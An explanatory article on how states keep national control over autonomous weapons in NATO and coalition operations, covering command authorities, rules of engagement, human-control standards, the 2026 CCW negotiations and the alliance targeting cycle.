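# National control over autonomous weapons in allied and coalition operations

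## Who decides to fire when several countries fight together?

States fighting as allies share radar pictures, data networks and, increasingly, weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human action. But each state still has its own law on when its forces may fire and its own policy on how far a machine may take part in that decision. National control over autonomous weapons covers the ways a state keeps its say in these decisions within a combined force: the terms on which it lends troops, the restrictions it attaches to them, the officers it posts to allied headquarters, and the limits it has engineers build into equipment.

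Much of the public material comes from NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, which publishes much of its doctrine for commanders. Doctrine guides commanders but does not bind governments as a treaty would. Orders for particular operations are mostly secret, so outsiders have to infer from the published doctrine how a real engagement would run.

### What a state lends and what it keeps

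*AJP-01*, NATO's top-level doctrine, defines full command as the authority to give orders on every aspect of military operations and administration. It exists only within a country's own services. When governments place troops under a NATO or coalition commander from another country, they delegate only lesser authorities. The table gives shortened versions of NATO's definitions.

| Authority | What the holder may do | Where it stops |
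|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give orders on all operational and administrative matters | Exists only within national services |
| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy units, reassign forces, pass narrower authority down | No responsibility for administration |
| Operational control | Direct forces to specific missions or tasks, usually within limits of function, time or place | No separate use of a unit's component parts; no administrative or logistic control |
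| Tactical command | Give forces tasks that serve a mission from higher authority | Can pass on tactical control only |
| Tactical control | Direct movements and manoeuvres in detail, usually locally | Only what the assigned task needs |

If a government lends a missile battery under operational control, the allied commander may order it to guard a port for a month. The commander may not discipline the crew, or give the battery's radar to another unit without the lending state's agreement. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) lets a commander with operational command use forces throughout the assigned area, while operational control ties their use to the strategic plan approved by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, where every member state has a seat. The commander is usually the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's senior operational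 commander.

A government formally places its forces under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) through a transfer of authority, which is limited to stated purposes and leaves full command with the government. The North Atlantic Council first approves an operation plan and releases an order to execute it. After an activation order, governments hand over the forces they have declared, at the port of embarkation or an assembly area. Each state controls its own units until then and sets the conditions of the transfer, such as function, time and location.

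Once SACEUR has the forces, NATO commanders delegate authority over them down the chain of command, and NATO holds that no commander can pass on more authority than they received. A condition that a government sets when it transfers its forces therefore still applies to the captain who runs the battery. A superior can also tighten the conditions, or take authority back from a subordinate in the middle of a task.

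The lending state keeps influence over its forces in other ways. Its own chain of command often runs alongside NATO's, and it remains responsible for disciplining its troops throughout. In notes it added to the NATO text, the British Ministry of Defence commits to "multiple touchpoints" in allied headquarters to keep national oversight of its forces. A government can also opt out of part of the doctrine. At the front of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), France states that it will not implement a provision under which SACEUR would directly task dual-capable aircraft, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, in nuclear operations. NATO also warns commanders to expect members to change their contributions, add restrictions or cancel deployments as their determination rises and falls.

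### Permission to fire

None of the five definitions in the table mentions firing at a target. Tactical control, the most detailed of them, concerns movements and manoeuvres. A commander may therefore have the right to place a battery on a hill but not to have it shoot at a given aircraft. The power to order or permit fire at a particular target or class of targets is called engagement authority, and other instruments specify who holds it.

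Rules of engagement, the main control on the use of force, are orders that say when, where and against what a force may use weapons. NATO describes its own as directives on the "circumstances, conditions, degree and manner" for the use of force, and also applies them to conduct that others might see as provocative, even in peacetime. The North Atlantic Council authorises them when it approves the operation plan. Commanders at any level can request a change, with reasons, but only the Council can grant it. The American definition, which the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) takes from U.S. joint doctrine, refers only to United States forces. It covers the circumstances and limitations under which they will begin or continue combat with forces they encounter.

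The two frames can coexist because every contingent remains subject to its own country's laws and rules on the use of force even after Council approval. Governments issue extra instructions to make sure their troops comply. Any such instruction that prevents a NATO commander from using the troops fully in line with the approved plan is a national caveat. A caveat may bar troops from part of the theatre, or from actions that the common rules of engagement permit everyone else to take. NATO calls early notice of caveats "imperative" because they affect which troops a commander can send on which tasks.

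Self-defence falls partly outside this structure. NATO's rules of engagement do not limit the inherent right of individuals and units to defend themselves against an actual or imminent attack. But NATO concedes that its members interpret this right differently and that some, for example, do not allow deadly force to protect property. Sentries from different countries may therefore have different permission to shoot, even when they guard the same gate under the same allied rules.

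Air defence depends on pre-delegation, which is permission given in advance to fire when stated conditions are met, because there is sometimes no time to ask the commander. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, lower control posts can exercise the area air defence commander's authority within conditions and limits that the commander sets according to the level of threat and the complexity of the engagement. One tool for this is the weapons control status, a standing order on how freely batteries may shoot. If the permission goes to a machine rather than a crew, sensors and software, instead of a person, determine whether the conditions are met.

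### Refusing for oneself and refusing for everyone

Here, a veto means a refusal given before an engagement begins. Most states in a coalition can veto what their own forces do, but very few can veto what the coalition does.

The red card holder is the officer who exercises national control in an allied headquarters. NATO advises that in all types of operations a transfer of authority should come with a national representative who can veto missions or tasks in accordance with national caveats, the restrictions that the representative's government has already set. The veto covers only that country's forces. If a government will not let its aircraft bomb a bridge, the commander can look for another ally whose government will.

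A state can formally veto action by the whole alliance only in the North Atlantic Council. NATO acts by consensus, so a single member can block the mission, the operation plan or the rules of engagement, and then no ally acts under the NATO flag. This power is greatest before the operation starts. After the Council has approved the plan, a member that objects to a particular strike can generally withhold only its own forces.

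A state's refusal can have a wider effect when its allies depend on it. If only one ally has an aircraft that can carry out the mission, its red card may stop the mission altogether. A state also has leverage if the force needs its territory, because NATO requires the host's clearance before deploying or staging forces there. Neither kind of leverage gives a state a general right to forbid its allies to fire.

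An override comes later than a veto. It is a human intervention that stops or changes an engagement a machine has already begun. The person intervening must be watching the weapon and have a working link to it and enough time to act, so a red card holder at a planning meeting cannot do it.

### Where the human stands

The U.S. Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote this definition from the 2017 text of the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. The definition includes weapons with a human supervisor who can step in, because they can still select and engage targets if the supervisor does nothing.

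Other governments define autonomous weapons differently. In 2018 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent, and China told a United Nations expert group that autonomous weapons, among other features, cannot be stopped once started. A missile battery that fires by itself at anything matching a stored profile, and that has an off switch, is autonomous by the American definition but not by the Chinese description, and probably not by the British one. Allies who promise each other never to use autonomous weapons may have different machines in mind, so the broad American definition is more useful for comparing them.

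The human usually has one of three positions. A person "in the loop" approves each engagement before the weapon fires. American policy calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. Cherry and Johnson show that it may still find, track and prioritise targets, and even time the shot, provided a human operator has selected the target or the specific group of targets.

A weapon with an operator "on the loop" finds, selects and fires at targets on its own while the operator watches and can stop it. If the operator hesitates or the data link fails, the engagement continues, unless the designers have made the weapon stop when it loses contact. A weapon with an operator "in the loop" would not fire in either case, because it needs the operator's approval first.

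When the human is "out of the loop", people act only beforehand. They choose the kind of target, the area and the period, and then activate the weapon. This fully pre-delegates the decision to fire to a machine, so a government that wants to refuse some class of engagement has to make sure the settings exclude it before activation.

Each state decides for itself which of these positions it requires for each kind of engagement. The least human involvement it will accept is its national threshold.

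### Three allies and one object

Suppose three allies, A, B and C, have joined their air defences in one network run by an allied commander. A's radar detects an object flying over C, and B's missile battery can hit it. A requires a human to approve each engagement. B lets its battery fire autonomously inside an area that B has approved in advance. C accepts autonomous fire only in self-defence. Suppose also that a state which bars autonomous fire in some situation would still let a human approve the shot.

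The case is hypothetical. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a similar one, in which the third ally is more permissive and treats the engagement as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. What each threshold permits depends on where the object is and what it is doing.

| The object is | A's threshold | B's threshold | C's threshold |
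|---|---|---|---|
| Inside B's area, attacking | Human approves | Battery may fire alone | Battery may fire alone |
| Inside B's area, not attacking | Human approves | Battery may fire alone | Human approves |
| Outside B's area, attacking | Human approves | Human approves | Battery may fire alone |
| Outside B's area, not attacking | Human approves | Human approves | Human approves |

There is no row in which all three would let the battery fire by itself. B is stricter than C in some rows and less strict in others.

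The allied commander is the obvious person to settle this. If A and B have both transferred their units under operational control, the commander can task A's radar to watch the sector and B's battery to defend it. The commander can also order the battery to wait for human approval every time, since a superior may use less authority than the states have given. But no allied commander can lift a restriction that A has placed on its own forces. The commander could therefore impose A's threshold on the whole network. NATO's definitions of command don't require this, however, and B may have joined on the understanding that its battery could react at once.

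A has less control over whether B fires than its restriction suggests, because the restriction binds A's personnel, who operate a radar and don't fire anything. A's red card holder can refuse the radar's task, but once the track is on the network, B's battery has the data it needs to fire. NATO's definition of a caveat concerns the use of the restricting state's own assets. A could also set conditions on how others use its data only if a separate agreement between the allies allowed it.

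C has supplied neither the sensor nor the weapon, so its rule on autonomous fire governs forces that are taking no part. Its claim to a say rests on territory. NATO holds that visiting forces should respect the host's domestic law, and it makes its air and missile defence commander responsible for coordinating with host-nation systems. Coordination gives C a say but does not clearly give it a veto over a single shot. C may, however, have negotiated a veto in exchange for access.

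The Council could try to close the gap in the rules of engagement by setting the same human role for every battery on the network. Any of the three governments could block that rule. If it passed, it would give everyone the same permission, but each government could still add a caveat requiring more of its own forces.

NATO accepts that irreconcilable differences over orders may have to go up the chain of command to be resolved at the strategic level. That is sensible for a dispute about next week's mission, but it doesn't help if the object will have crossed C in less time than a telephone call takes. Oktenli argues that autonomous engagement exists to run faster than a commander's deliberate decision, so anyone who appeals to the commander is describing the slow system that autonomy replaces. His article is an opinion piece that names no incident in which allied thresholds conflicted, and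 he does not claim that the problem is a crisis yet. He also says little about what a commander can do in advance, when there is time to fix the network's settings. But the gap he describes follows from NATO's own definitions, which set out who may direct a unit and leave each state's rules on force in place.

Unless the allies agree otherwise in advance, B's threshold will most likely apply, because B's crew and software control the launcher. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form and that the shared system default to the most restrictive one, which is A's in every row of the table. B could then no longer let the launcher fire autonomously inside its approved area, even at an object that is already attacking.

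## What do allies mean by human control, and where do they differ?

If allies are to declare their thresholds to a shared system, as Oktenli proposes, each has to decide what it means by human involvement. A's rule that a human must approve every engagement does not settle this, because an officer could satisfy it by pressing the approval button every four seconds without looking at the screen. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued since 2013 about what else a state should ask for. Most of them use the phrase "meaningful human control", a disputed standard requiring people to keep substantive, informed control over each use of force.

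The main forum for debate about human control is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a text.

### Where the phrase came from

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns on weapons. Article 36 wanted people to keep meaningful control over individual attacks. Meaningful human control was already a major theme when CCW members first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014.

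Supporters of human control wanted different things from it. As Horowitz and Scharre describe them, some treat it as a means of complying with the existing laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. They would require nothing more of a weapon that complied. Others would make control a separate legal requirement, so that a weapon without it would be unlawful even if it never broke another rule. Some of them argue that the law has always implied this requirement, and that nobody wrote it down because nobody could use force without controlling it directly.

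If B's battery only ever shot down hostile missiles, a state that treats human control as a means of complying with the law would have no legal complaint, but one that treats control as a separate requirement could still object. B could not answer that objection by pointing to the battery's record.

People who want a separate requirement have several worries. If a battery malfunctions and hits an airliner, perhaps nobody chose that target and nobody will answer for it. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, which some think a person should make even if a machine could do it lawfully. A faulty autonomous weapon could also attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it. A government can make a named officer answerable for the battery, and it can reduce the danger of runaway faults with testing and an off switch. Only the moral worry clearly requires a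 person to decide about the particular target.

### Applying the tests to A, B and C

Of the three allies, A wants a human to approve every engagement, B lets its battery fire autonomously inside an approved area, and C accepts autonomous fire only in self-defence.

Article 36's formula, meaningful control over individual attacks, does not specify what counts as one attack. If each launch is an attack, neither B's nor C's threshold meets the formula, because both allow launches that no person has decided on. B could reply that the night's defence of the area is a single operation, which its officers controlled when they switched the battery on. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, but does not specify how many launches make up one attack.

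Horowitz and Scharre propose a three-part test. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must ensure effective control.

B can pass this test without anyone approving the shot, provided that when its officers activated the battery, they understood what it would do and knew what traffic to expect in the area. But they depend on A's radar, and unless A has told them how often it misclassifies objects, they may lack the information they need, even if they know their own launcher well. A's threshold does not guarantee a pass either, since an officer who approves a symbol on a screen without knowing what information it is based on has not made an informed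 decision. Horowitz and Scharre do not require anyone to see the target, though. In their view, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range still has meaningful control, despite relying entirely on sensors and computers.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea further for Article 36 in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They require predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. They also require timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention, and a framework of accountability. The condition on intervention is the hardest for B. An operator who watches the battery and can stop it would meet this condition against a slow drone, but may have no real chance to intervene against a missile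 that crosses the area in ten seconds. B's compliance would therefore vary with the target, even though its rule stays the same.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

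Tracking requires the battery to behave differently when the reasons for firing change, whether or not anyone is present when it fires. B's battery responds to the boundary of the approved area. If its software can't distinguish an attacking aircraft from one that has strayed off course, it can't respond to C's reason for limiting autonomous fire to self-defence. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons should count when the states that supply the radar, the launcher and the airspace disagree.

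Tracing could fail for a different reason, which is that nobody understands enough of the whole system to foresee that it might shoot down an airliner. A's engineers may know only the radar's weaknesses, B's officers only the launcher's, and a contractor only how the network merges tracks from several sensors. Tracing would then fail even if one of A's officers had approved the shot, so A's threshold protects less than it appears to.

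Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), start from what the user does not know. The surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so the person who activates it does not choose the specific target, time or place of the strike. To compensate, they combine three kinds of control:

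- controls on the weapon's parameters of use, such as the type of target, the area, the duration and a way to deactivate it;
- controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates;
- controls through human–machine interaction, which let a user supervise the weapon and step in.

Each of the three allies holds one of these: B sets the battery's parameters, C can shape the environment, for instance by closing its airspace to civilian flights, and A's demand concerns the interaction between people and the machine. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the law requires a user to have reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects and to be able to limit them. If C closes the airspace, B's officers can be fairly sure when they activate the battery that it will not encounter an airliner. If C keeps a civilian corridor open, they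 need tighter parameters or a person who checks each track. The amount of human supervision B needs therefore depends partly on what C does, and a threshold that fixes only the human's position does not account for this.

### Is the term too vague to use?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". In their view, the argument would at best move on to what "meaningful" means, and at worst states would write an undefined term into an international agreement and make bad policy.

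Defenders of the standard reply that the adjective matters less than what states require under it. Boulanin and colleagues found that governments and experts used many terms, among them "appropriate levels of human judgement" and "sufficient level of human involvement", but all accepted that people must exert some form of control over weapons. They disagreed about how and when. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), likewise held that how control is characterised matters more than which term is chosen. It also wanted a ban on systems that inherently lack such control, however states describe it.

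This reply is partly right, because a list of measures tells an engineer more than the word "meaningful" does. But the measures diplomats have drafted also contain vague terms. For example, diplomats want people to be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", without specifying how many seconds that allows, which is critical in missile defence. Allies that want to build a threshold into a shared network would have to agree on the number.

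### Control before activation

Some people think it is a mistake to emphasise control during the engagement. Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave for doctors in case they later cannot decide for themselves. Commanders would deliberate while they had time and authorise in advance what the weapon may do. Two Dutch government advisory bodies made a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), which places human control in a "wider loop" that includes choosing the target, weapon and conditions, and deciding to activate the weapon.

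The case for exercising control before activation is strong in missile defence. An officer who has studied the airspace for a week, with advice from a lawyer and an intelligence analyst, probably makes a better decision than one who has four seconds to approve a track. In a coalition, A and C can also read a directive and object to it before B activates the battery. They are unlikely to be able to object once a missile is in the air.

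Against it, Boulanin and colleagues point out that autonomy increases the distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision and its consequences. A commander who signs a directive on Monday does not know that an airliner will divert through the area on Thursday. The directive's value therefore depends on the limits it places on area, duration and targets, and someone has to be able to withdraw it when the facts change. A supporter of advance command can accept all of this, but B and A would still disagree about whether a person must also consider the particular target.

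### Missile defence and strikes near civilians

The United States objects that no single threshold can suit every weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, describes the American view that the human judgement needed varies by system, domain, mission and even function within one weapon. In the paper's example, a defensive system that shoots down drones in a high-threat environment may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area before it attacks) in a crowded city. American delegates also fear that fixed standards would slow their forces against opponents who accept none.

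However, a common rule need not demand the same human role everywhere. The ICRC's proposals vary with the target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Objects that become targets only through their use are riskier. An army may carry soldiers in a civilian bus for a day and then return it to its route, where an autonomous weapon activated earlier might hit it with passengers on board. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Under these rules, B's battery could fire at missiles, but an autonomous weapon could not lawfully target buses or soldiers.

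The United States would answer that such lines are arbitrary and that good commanders do not need them. Mako and Al-Thani, who are broadly sympathetic to the flexible approach, doubt that it works when there are very many targets. They cite accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza after October 2023. According to these accounts, operators spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The reported error rate was 10 percent.

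Lavender recommended targets but did not fire at them, so it was not an autonomous weapon, and the accounts concern Israeli rather than American rules. But they count against A's threshold at least as much as against the flexible standard because, if they are accurate, a human approved each strike, as A requires. Experiments on human supervisors offer evidence on how often approval becomes a formality.

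### National policies

The United States governs autonomous weapons through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in deciding to use force. Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, take this to mean that people can understand, intervene in and override a system when necessary. Their example, a naval operator who authorises an attack by a semi-autonomous munition, is narrower than the directive, which also covers fully autonomous weapons and so must allow people to exercise some of their judgement before activating the weapon.

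The United States has become more explicit in its opposition to the term "human control". At the CCW talks in March 2026, its delegates rejected the term and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argue that focusing too much on technical control over machines obscures the responsibility of commanders and operators. The Pentagon took a similar line at home in a recent dispute with the AI company Anthropic, when it resisted further contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use".

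The British Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) allows people to supervise a system in real time or control it through limits they set beforehand. Reports in May and June 2026 suggested that officials may relax the requirement.

In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a two-tier approach. States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. In 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and four other states proposed draft articles that based both the prohibitions and the regulations on existing humanitarian law, the part of the laws of war that protects people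 in armed conflict.

| State | Published standard | Must a person approve each engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force (directive updated in 2023) | No; the level depends on the system, mission and function |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate human involvement (2022) | No; limits set in advance may be enough |
| Germany | No weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command (2022 joint paper) | The joint paper contains no such general rule |
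| France | The 2022 joint paper; its Defence Ethics Committee also rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions | No general rule |
| Netherlands | The 2022 joint paper; a tradition of meaningful human control in the "wider loop" | No; people may exercise control in planning and activation |
| Australia | A "system of control" that runs from design to use (2019 working paper) | No; controls at several stages work together |

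None of these documents requires A's threshold for every weapon. All six would probably allow B's battery in some form, because B's officers choose the area and can switch the battery off. The European formula rules out a weapon "completely" outside human control, a description that would fit only if a government had given up a great deal of command over the weapon. The published policies differ less than the words "judgment", "involvement" and "control" suggest. The sharper differences may lie in rules for particular weapons and operations, which governments mostly keep secret.

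### What NATO has agreed

NATO has six Principles of Responsible Use for artificial intelligence in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In its published plan for autonomous systems, NATO applies all six to systems that use AI and calls them a common baseline for trust and for equipment that works together. Its 2021 AI strategy defines responsibility as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

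Allies have therefore agreed that some person remains responsible and that people should be able to switch off a misbehaving system, but they have not agreed on a level of human control. The plan lists "a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems" among the outcomes NATO wants, which implies that the allies did not have one when they wrote it. It also describes a future in which allies deploy connected systems together while they "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". NATO seems to expect A, B and C to keep different thresholds and find a way to work together despite those differences.

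For lethal weapons, NATO refers its members to the CCW and the guiding principles that the treaty's members endorsed in 2019. Under those principles, humanitarian law applies to all weapons, and humans keep responsibility for decisions to use them because a machine cannot be held accountable. But Boulanin and colleagues report that the CCW's expert group concluded in the same year that the type and degree of human involvement needed "further clarification", so NATO has tied its position to a negotiation that had left the main question open.

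### What the UN text requires

The negotiation took its present form in 2024, when the Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, began drafting elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained a version of the control standard with practical detail. States were to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by means that included the following:

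- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limiting target types, duration, geographical area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time;
- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
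- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

A battery could satisfy every item on the draft's list and still fire without anyone approving the shot. The draft did not adopt A's threshold, and its limits on area and target are close to what B already does. To satisfy the list, B would also have to cap the number of engagements, which its rule in the example does not do. The draft introduced the list with "should", so these measures would have been weaker than its outright prohibitions.

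Some delegations wanted more, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter on the talks, describes one that called for a ban on systems that do not allow for meaningful or context-appropriate control. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 at the March 2026 session. A July version required the weapon to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep those requirements.

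The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes. These changes removed the four requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, along with references to design and development and to ethical considerations. They also narrowed the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. The United States also sought flexibility on human judgement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

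These cuts favour the view that human control is a means of complying with existing law. They also remove the text's clearest support for the moral objection to letting a machine choose a target, which does not depend on whether the machine complies with the law. The loss of traceability and explainability also matters for a coalition, because B's officers need that kind of information about A's radar.

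The definition covers more weapons than B might like. On the last day, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that it covers any weapon that "is capable of" operating in the way it describes, whatever its designers' purpose or its primary function. On that reading, B's battery remains a lethal autonomous weapons system even if the allied commander orders the crew to approve every shot. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not if they have named only a class of targets and the machine decides which objects belong to it. B's crew is therefore probably choosing the targets if it designates six incoming drones, but the battery is choosing them if the crew tells it to shoot at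 any drone in the area. American policy draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

States that agreed on the wording still disagreed about what it requires. Türkiye, a NATO member, stated for the record at the same meeting that references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, records other states' reactions. Russia held that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria, which is outside NATO, complained of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute and warned against a "myriad of national approaches". The United Kingdom welcomed the consensus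 and called for a new mandate that could command broad support, without asking for a treaty.

Under the Turkish and Russian readings, A, B and C could all keep their thresholds and claim to comply. An ally would struggle to use the September text to show that another ally's threshold was too low, unless the weapon broke humanitarian law anyway.

### The review conference of November 2026

CCW members then had to decide what to do with the text at their Seventh Review Conference, a five-day meeting in Geneva that ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the approach failed after the United States,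 Russia and Israel opposed it. NATO allies were on both sides, with Belgium co-sponsoring the proposal and the United States opposing it.

Members instead gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the group's task as developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol to the convention or take another legal form. Procedural disputes prevented the conference from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols.

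Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) also reports the ICRC's view that states had missed an opportunity. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but in the CCW a single objection can override that majority.

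Supporters of a treaty could pursue one outside the CCW. In den Bosch warned in March, in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that some countries might seek a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. A treaty made there would bind only the states that joined it. If Belgium joined and the United States did not, the two allies would work in the same air defence network under different legal obligations as well as different policies.

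## How does a country block a planned coalition strike?

Allies have to agree on what to bomb even when their treaties and policies differ. A national veto should be most likely to work when the coalition plans an attack days ahead, because a national officer then has time to read the file on the target, ask a lawyer and call the capital.

NATO chooses targets and matches weapons to them through a procedure called the joint targeting cycle. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases. It covers deliberate attacks on known targets and quicker ones on targets that appear during an operation, but not close combat.

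### One bridge through the cycle

Suppose a NATO commander wants to destroy a railway bridge. An enemy army moves tanks across it, and civilians take the train over it to work.

In the first phase, the commander sets objectives within limits laid down by the North Atlantic Council. The Council approves target sets, which are broad groups such as transport or electric power, rather than individual bridges. If any member withholds consent to the set that includes the bridge, no ally under NATO command may strike it. The Council can also tell SACEUR to send sensitive targets up for review. SACEUR may approve such a target, reject it or refer it to the Council. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it. If the Council has reserved decisions on railway bridges for itself, a single government can block the strike on this one.

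In the second phase, analysts establish where the bridge is, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. A board chaired by the commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, then decides whether to validate it as a target. States can nominate targets and run their own quality checks first, but the bridge can go on the joint list without every ally's consent. An ally's silence at this stage is not approval of a strike. NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the previous edition of the doctrine, specified that targets on the joint list have no final legal clearance until the commander's staff select them for attack.

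In the third phase, planners match the bridge with a weapon and estimate the collateral damage. Lawyers advise throughout, and allied lawyers can reach different answers from the same file. Under NATO's text, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be contributing to military action if there is doubt. The United States entered a reservation because, in its view, customary law contains no such presumption. It also rejected a passage that protects a hospital used by the enemy as a command post as long as the hospital still treats patients. An ally's lawyer might therefore refuse a target that an American lawyer would approve.

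Governments may also accept different numbers of civilian deaths. The Council authorises a level of collateral damage for the whole operation, and the commander must refer any target that exceeds their delegated authority to a higher level. States often set their own limits for their forces.

In the fourth phase, the commander approves a prioritised target list, which is a formal order to the air, land and naval commands to attack those targets. In the fifth, the air command turns its share of the list into an air tasking order, which assigns the missions. The last phase is damage assessment. If the commander's staff recommend a second attack on the bridge, a government that agreed to the first can still refuse.

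| Stage | How a state can refuse | What happens to the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of target sets | Withhold consent in the Council | No ally may attack it under NATO command |
| Target list | Object, or supply contrary intelligence | The commander decides whether it stays on the list |
| Legal and collateral damage review | Apply its own law and casualty limit to its own forces | Another ally may still accept it |
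| Assignment of aircraft | Veto the use of its own aircraft | The commander can ask another ally |
| Final approval | Refer the strike to the capital and withhold its forces | The commander can wait, cancel or reassign it |

The state where the bridge stands has a further power because, according to NATO, a host nation gives consent to all NATO targeting activities on its soil. It may also have a representative on the board that coordinates targets. C's position is therefore much stronger when NATO plans to bomb something on its territory than in the earlier air-defence example, where it was unclear whether C could veto a single shot over that territory.

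### What the red card holder can do and see

The 2021 doctrine dropped the term "red card holder", but the job still exists under the name "national approval authority". The officer works at SHAPE (SACEUR's headquarters) or at the task force's headquarters, with support from national legal, policy and targeting advisers.

Each government decides which targets its officer may approve alone and which the officer must refer to the capital for clearance. It might, for example, let the officer accept any target with no expected civilian deaths and reserve all others for the defence minister. A government can also review targets that it considers sensitive but NATO does not. NATO asks for notice of these reviews well in advance so that planners can allow time for them.

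If state A's officer refuses to let A's forces strike a bridge, the coalition commander can assign it to state B's aircraft without asking A again, because A's veto covers only its own forces. If A supplied the intelligence or refuelled the bombers, there is a separate question of whether it is responsible for assisting B.

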